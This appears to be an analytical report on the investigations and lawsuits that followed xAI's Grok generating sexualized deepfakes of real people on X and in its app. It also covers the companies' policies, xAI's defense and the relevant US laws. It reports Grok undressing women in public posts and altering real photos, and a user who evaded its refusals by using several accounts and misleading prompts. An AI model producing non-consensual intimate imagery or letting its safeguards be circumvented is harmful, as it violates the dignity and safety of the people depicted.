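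In Britain, Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which lets it fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had found that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to accounts that had not proved their age, a fault not directly connected to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making findings.

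The remaining question is whether X did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material. As of the October update, Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision against X. It promised more news before the end of the year. The case covers only X, so a finding against the company would not settle what Grok's separate website and app may produce. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigations into X and xAI in February.

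The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify such risks themselves. The case still had no outcome on 3 December, when Vergnolle published a review of X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). None of the reports assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

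National authorities are also investigating. Ireland's data protection commissioner opened an inquiry in February. Paris prosecutors, who had widened an existing investigation to include sexual deepfakes, searched X's offices the same month. They summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new law is the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce existing law. That argument is convincing for Grok's replies on X, because X had a duty to assess risks well before the wave of image edits in December 2025. It is weaker for the standalone app, where testers kept finding the most explicit material, because a ban on the tools could apply there even if the Commission's case against X does not.

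## xAI's written rules and the dispute over responsibility

Much of what Grok produced broke rules that xAI had already written. The company's acceptable use policy, in force from January 2025, barred "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualization or exploitation of children (xAI, 2025). It also barred users from getting around safeguards unless they belonged to an official testing team or had xAI's "official blessing".

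The policy applied to "anyone using our Service", and users who broke it could lose their accounts. It contained no commitment about what Grok would refuse to make, so xAI could supply a button without breaking the policy, even if a user broke it by tapping that button.

The current version, published under the name of SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026 and is more specific.

| Subject | January 2025 policy | August 2026 policy |
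|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | No pornographic likenesses | The same ban, plus one on undressing real people or altering their image to show them in "an intimate or sexual context" |
| Children | No sexualization or exploitation | The same |
| Safeguards | No circumvention without permission | The same, with "jailbreaking" and "adversarial prompting" named |
| Origin of images | Users should disclose that they used AI | The same, plus a ban on removing watermarks |

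The ban on undressing closes a gap in the 2025 wording, which barely covered the edits that spread across X in January 2026 because few people would call a fake picture of a stranger in a bikini pornographic, even though it may humiliate her. The 2025 wording was still in force on 30 January, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against xAI, X and SpaceX.

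Neither version bans nudity as such. Musk has said Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", in line with R-rated films, IBTimes UK reported. xAI's terms of service also state that Grok may generate "sexual situations".

Google and OpenAI were stricter than xAI. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025) quotes The Verge's account that, in August 2025, their video generators, Veo and Sora, had safeguards against both sexual content and celebrity deepfakes. In 2026, IBTimes UK described both companies as keeping their generators away from explicit material. The main difference from xAI is therefore the treatment of invented adults. A generator that refuses all nudity doesn't need to distinguish real people from invented ones, but Musk's standard depends on doing so correctly every time, and Grok had no dependable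 way to do it.

### The case against xAI

Critics argue that xAI built and advertised a setting for nudity, knew that the tool could depict real people, and could have used the safeguards its rivals had. They conclude that xAI is responsible for the results, even when a user started the process.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an xAI employee had announced that Spicy mode "can do nudity". The evidence for the second is less direct. The Consumer Federation noted in its letter that one popular image dataset contained 102 million images of real people, but xAI does not disclose what it trained on. The limit on uploads is better evidence, since xAI had little reason to withhold Spicy mode from photographs that users uploaded unless it saw a risk to the people in them.

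The letter warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment and "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Less than five months later, such deepfakes did appear in large numbers, though through public edits on X. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026), the Consumer Federation's director of AI and privacy blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at xAI. The earlier warning makes it hard to deny that the outcome was foreseeable.

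Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, put it more bluntly, telling BBC News in August 2025 that this was misogyny "by design". RAINN, which runs the US National Sexual Assault Hotline, warned that Spicy would lead to sexual abuse. It wants developers to enforce clear boundaries around consent, build safeguards that users cannot easily bypass and, from the start, involve experts informed by survivors' experience. RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel, Sandi Johnson, told Politico that X had once been "a passive publisher" of what users made, but that adding Grok made the companies "co-conspirators".

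### What officials and campaigners asked for

Fifteen groups signed the Consumer Federation of America's letter of 14 August 2025, which the federation says was sent to the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, the 93 US Attorneys' Offices and the Federal Trade Commission. The groups asked for investigations under laws on non-consensual intimate imagery (nude or sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent), consumer protection and children's privacy. By their count, 38 states had laws covering AI-made images of this kind.

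The groups also objected to the design of the age check. The mobile app preselected 2000 as the user's year of birth, so an underage user only had to accept it. The website highlighted only the button for adults.

In January 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images* lists four demands:

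- make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material
- remove the material it had already produced
- act against the users responsible
- let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content

The last demand would have changed the design most. If a woman had turned off editing for her posts, a request to undress her in one of them would have failed however the user worded it. The setting would not have protected her in photographs that other people posted.

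The coalition accepted that users shared the blame, acknowledging "bad actors" and similar problems on other AI platforms (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). It still thought that Grok "merits special attention" because there was evidence that xAI's product had promoted such images and made them easy to produce.

California, which was not part of the coalition, sent its own demand that month. The letter, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. The attorney general's office said outright that the conduct violated California law, but this was a law enforcement agency's opinion, not a court's finding.

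### The lawsuits

The claims in the lawsuits are also allegations. Baltimore sued the companies on 24 March 2026 under its consumer protection ordinance. X told users it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and allowed only "consensually produced" adult nudity. The city alleges that these statements misled residents because Grok was making and posting material that the companies' own rules prohibited. It wants civil penalties, restitution, the surrender of profits and a court order to stop the practices.

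Under this approach, the city only has to prove that the companies misled consumers or treated them unfairly, so it doesn't need a law against making deepfakes.

Baltimore also alleges that Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool". The distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but does not protect a company for content it helped create. Grok generates the picture, and on X its account also posts it. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against xAI on 23 January, makes the same point about the public posts. xAI can answer that nothing appears until a user asks for it.

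Some of Baltimore's evidence is weak. The complaint cites "public-facing marketing" in which sexualizing real people in Spicy mode was "strictly prohibited", but its footnote links to grok-imagine.art, not xAI's x.ai domain. If someone else ran that site, xAI made no such promise there. The city also treats posts by Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" and "isolated cases" as admissions by the companies. One of these posts ends with "(214 chars)", a count of its own length, which suggests that the chatbot, not the company, wrote it.

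Virginia and Oregon each filed similar lawsuits on 23 November 2026. Stanciuc calls them the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Recent Press Releases* (2026), describes the state's case as one for "millions of Virginians" with X accounts whom the company misled about the safety of their data and images. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

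Virginia alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Its most specific evidence comes from the instructions xAI wrote for the chatbot's language model and published. According to the state, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and wrote that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage.

Virginia also alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about its new restrictions, because users could still make such images in the standalone app and on the website. X's announcement promised changes to "the Grok account", which, read literally, meant only the account on X. But Bloomberg Law's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), had no such limit, so at least one news organization gave readers a broader impression. Virginia can reasonably argue that ordinary users would have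 understood the announcement the same way.

OPB noted that both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Their complaints therefore add more to the legal dispute than to the public evidence about how Grok worked.

People who say that Grok made sexual images of them have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York on 15 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI failed to remove the results when she asked. Four people are bringing a proposed class action under pseudonyms in San José, California. xAI has asked the judge to pause that case during related criminal proceedings and wants to move it to Texas, KQED reported.

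### xAI's reply

xAI holds the people who misuse Grok responsible. In July 2026, it sued one of them, Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material.

According to Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM*, xAI alleges that Harwood turned real photographs of adults and minors into sexual deepfakes, using multiple accounts and misleading prompts to get past its safeguards. The company calls this "a calculated scheme" and wants damages and a permanent ban. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes* that xAI also said Grok had refused some of his prompts.

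This defense is serious because someone who picks a victim, opens several accounts and deceives the software is acting deliberately, and xAI's rules forbade it. The company also reports suspected child abuse material, and some of those reports have led to arrests. When misuse of image editing on X became widespread, the company introduced two restrictions within a week in January 2026. No filter catches everything, and a developer liable for every failure would probably block many lawful images too.

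FIRE, a US free-speech organization, supports part of this position. It argues that the First Amendment generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, whether AI-generated or not, and that new government powers over speech would go too far. But its argument against broad regulation does not excuse xAI from answering in court, and FIRE counts the possibility of lawsuits among the "powerful incentives" for the company to improve its safeguards.

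xAI's reply fits the allegations against Harwood much better than it fits the Taylor Swift videos. The Verge's reporter used the app as xAI had designed it and did not attack any safeguard. xAI could argue that she broke its ban on pornographic likenesses, but its own app had offered her the preset for a picture of a named celebrity. Prosecuting offenders would not have prevented that result either, because the fault was in the product. Nor did xAI tighten its protections promptly; within days it had made the tool free.

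Users did not have to trick Grok into making the bikini edits either. X banned Grok's account from making them two weeks after Musk's own bikini post but eight months after the first reports of Grok undressing women, so the claim that X responded promptly depends on which date is the starting point.

The refusals that worked also weaken the critics' argument. Imagine refused the reporter's typed request for nudity, and Spicy did not sexualize the pictures of children she tried. Virginia's allegation that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" is therefore too broad, at least for August 2025. These controls also make it less likely that xAI wanted Grok to produce nude videos of Swift. McGlynn's "by design" is accurate for nudity in general, but nobody has shown that xAI intended Grok to produce nudity of real people.

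However, the same refusals strengthen a charge of carelessness, under which a company can be responsible for a foreseeable result it never wanted. xAI had recognized the danger of applying Spicy to real photographs but did not extend that limit to generated pictures of named celebrities.

After Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualized imagery, the company condemned such content and promised to pursue bad actors, according to Focal News' *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery* (2026). A claim in London's High Court also concerns whether the developer is responsible for what its users make, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

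### The Take It Down Act and the makers of tools

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, has separate rules for people and platforms. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person depicted is an adult and three if they are a minor. For an AI-made image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that publication caused harm or that the publisher intended it to. These criminal rules took effect immediately.

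Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026, after the wave of edits on X. The 35 attorneys general had already urged xAI to honor removal requests.

The Act does not ban building an image generator or using one in private. The topless video of Swift was not an offense under the Act when it appeared on the reporter's phone, because nobody had published it. RAINN's statement that Spicy mode violates the Act therefore goes further than the text supports. How the Act applies to X is less clear, because Grok's own account published the pictures there. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company published them "knowingly" when its software posted them automatically. Even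 then, the Act would not cover ordinary bikini pictures, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct.

Minnesota went further with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. It prohibits website operators and software developers from allowing users to create realistic images of an identifiable person that reveal an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. The state can seek $500,000 per violation. Because the wording refers to an original photo, it applies more clearly to edits of uploaded pictures than to the Swift video, which started from an AI-made still.

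xAI sued to block the law as a restriction on free speech. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) argues that the company sued too late, had not shown irreparable harm and would probably lose on the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank accepted the first two points in September and left the law in force. In the ruling, which MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes, Frank referred to "undisputed harm" from the technology but called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

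On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI pursues its case. In its appeal, the company said that Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). But xAI had told the lower court that it would suspend features in Minnesota for fear of fines. The two statements could both be true if the protections work most of the time, because at $500,000 per violation even a few failures would be expensive.
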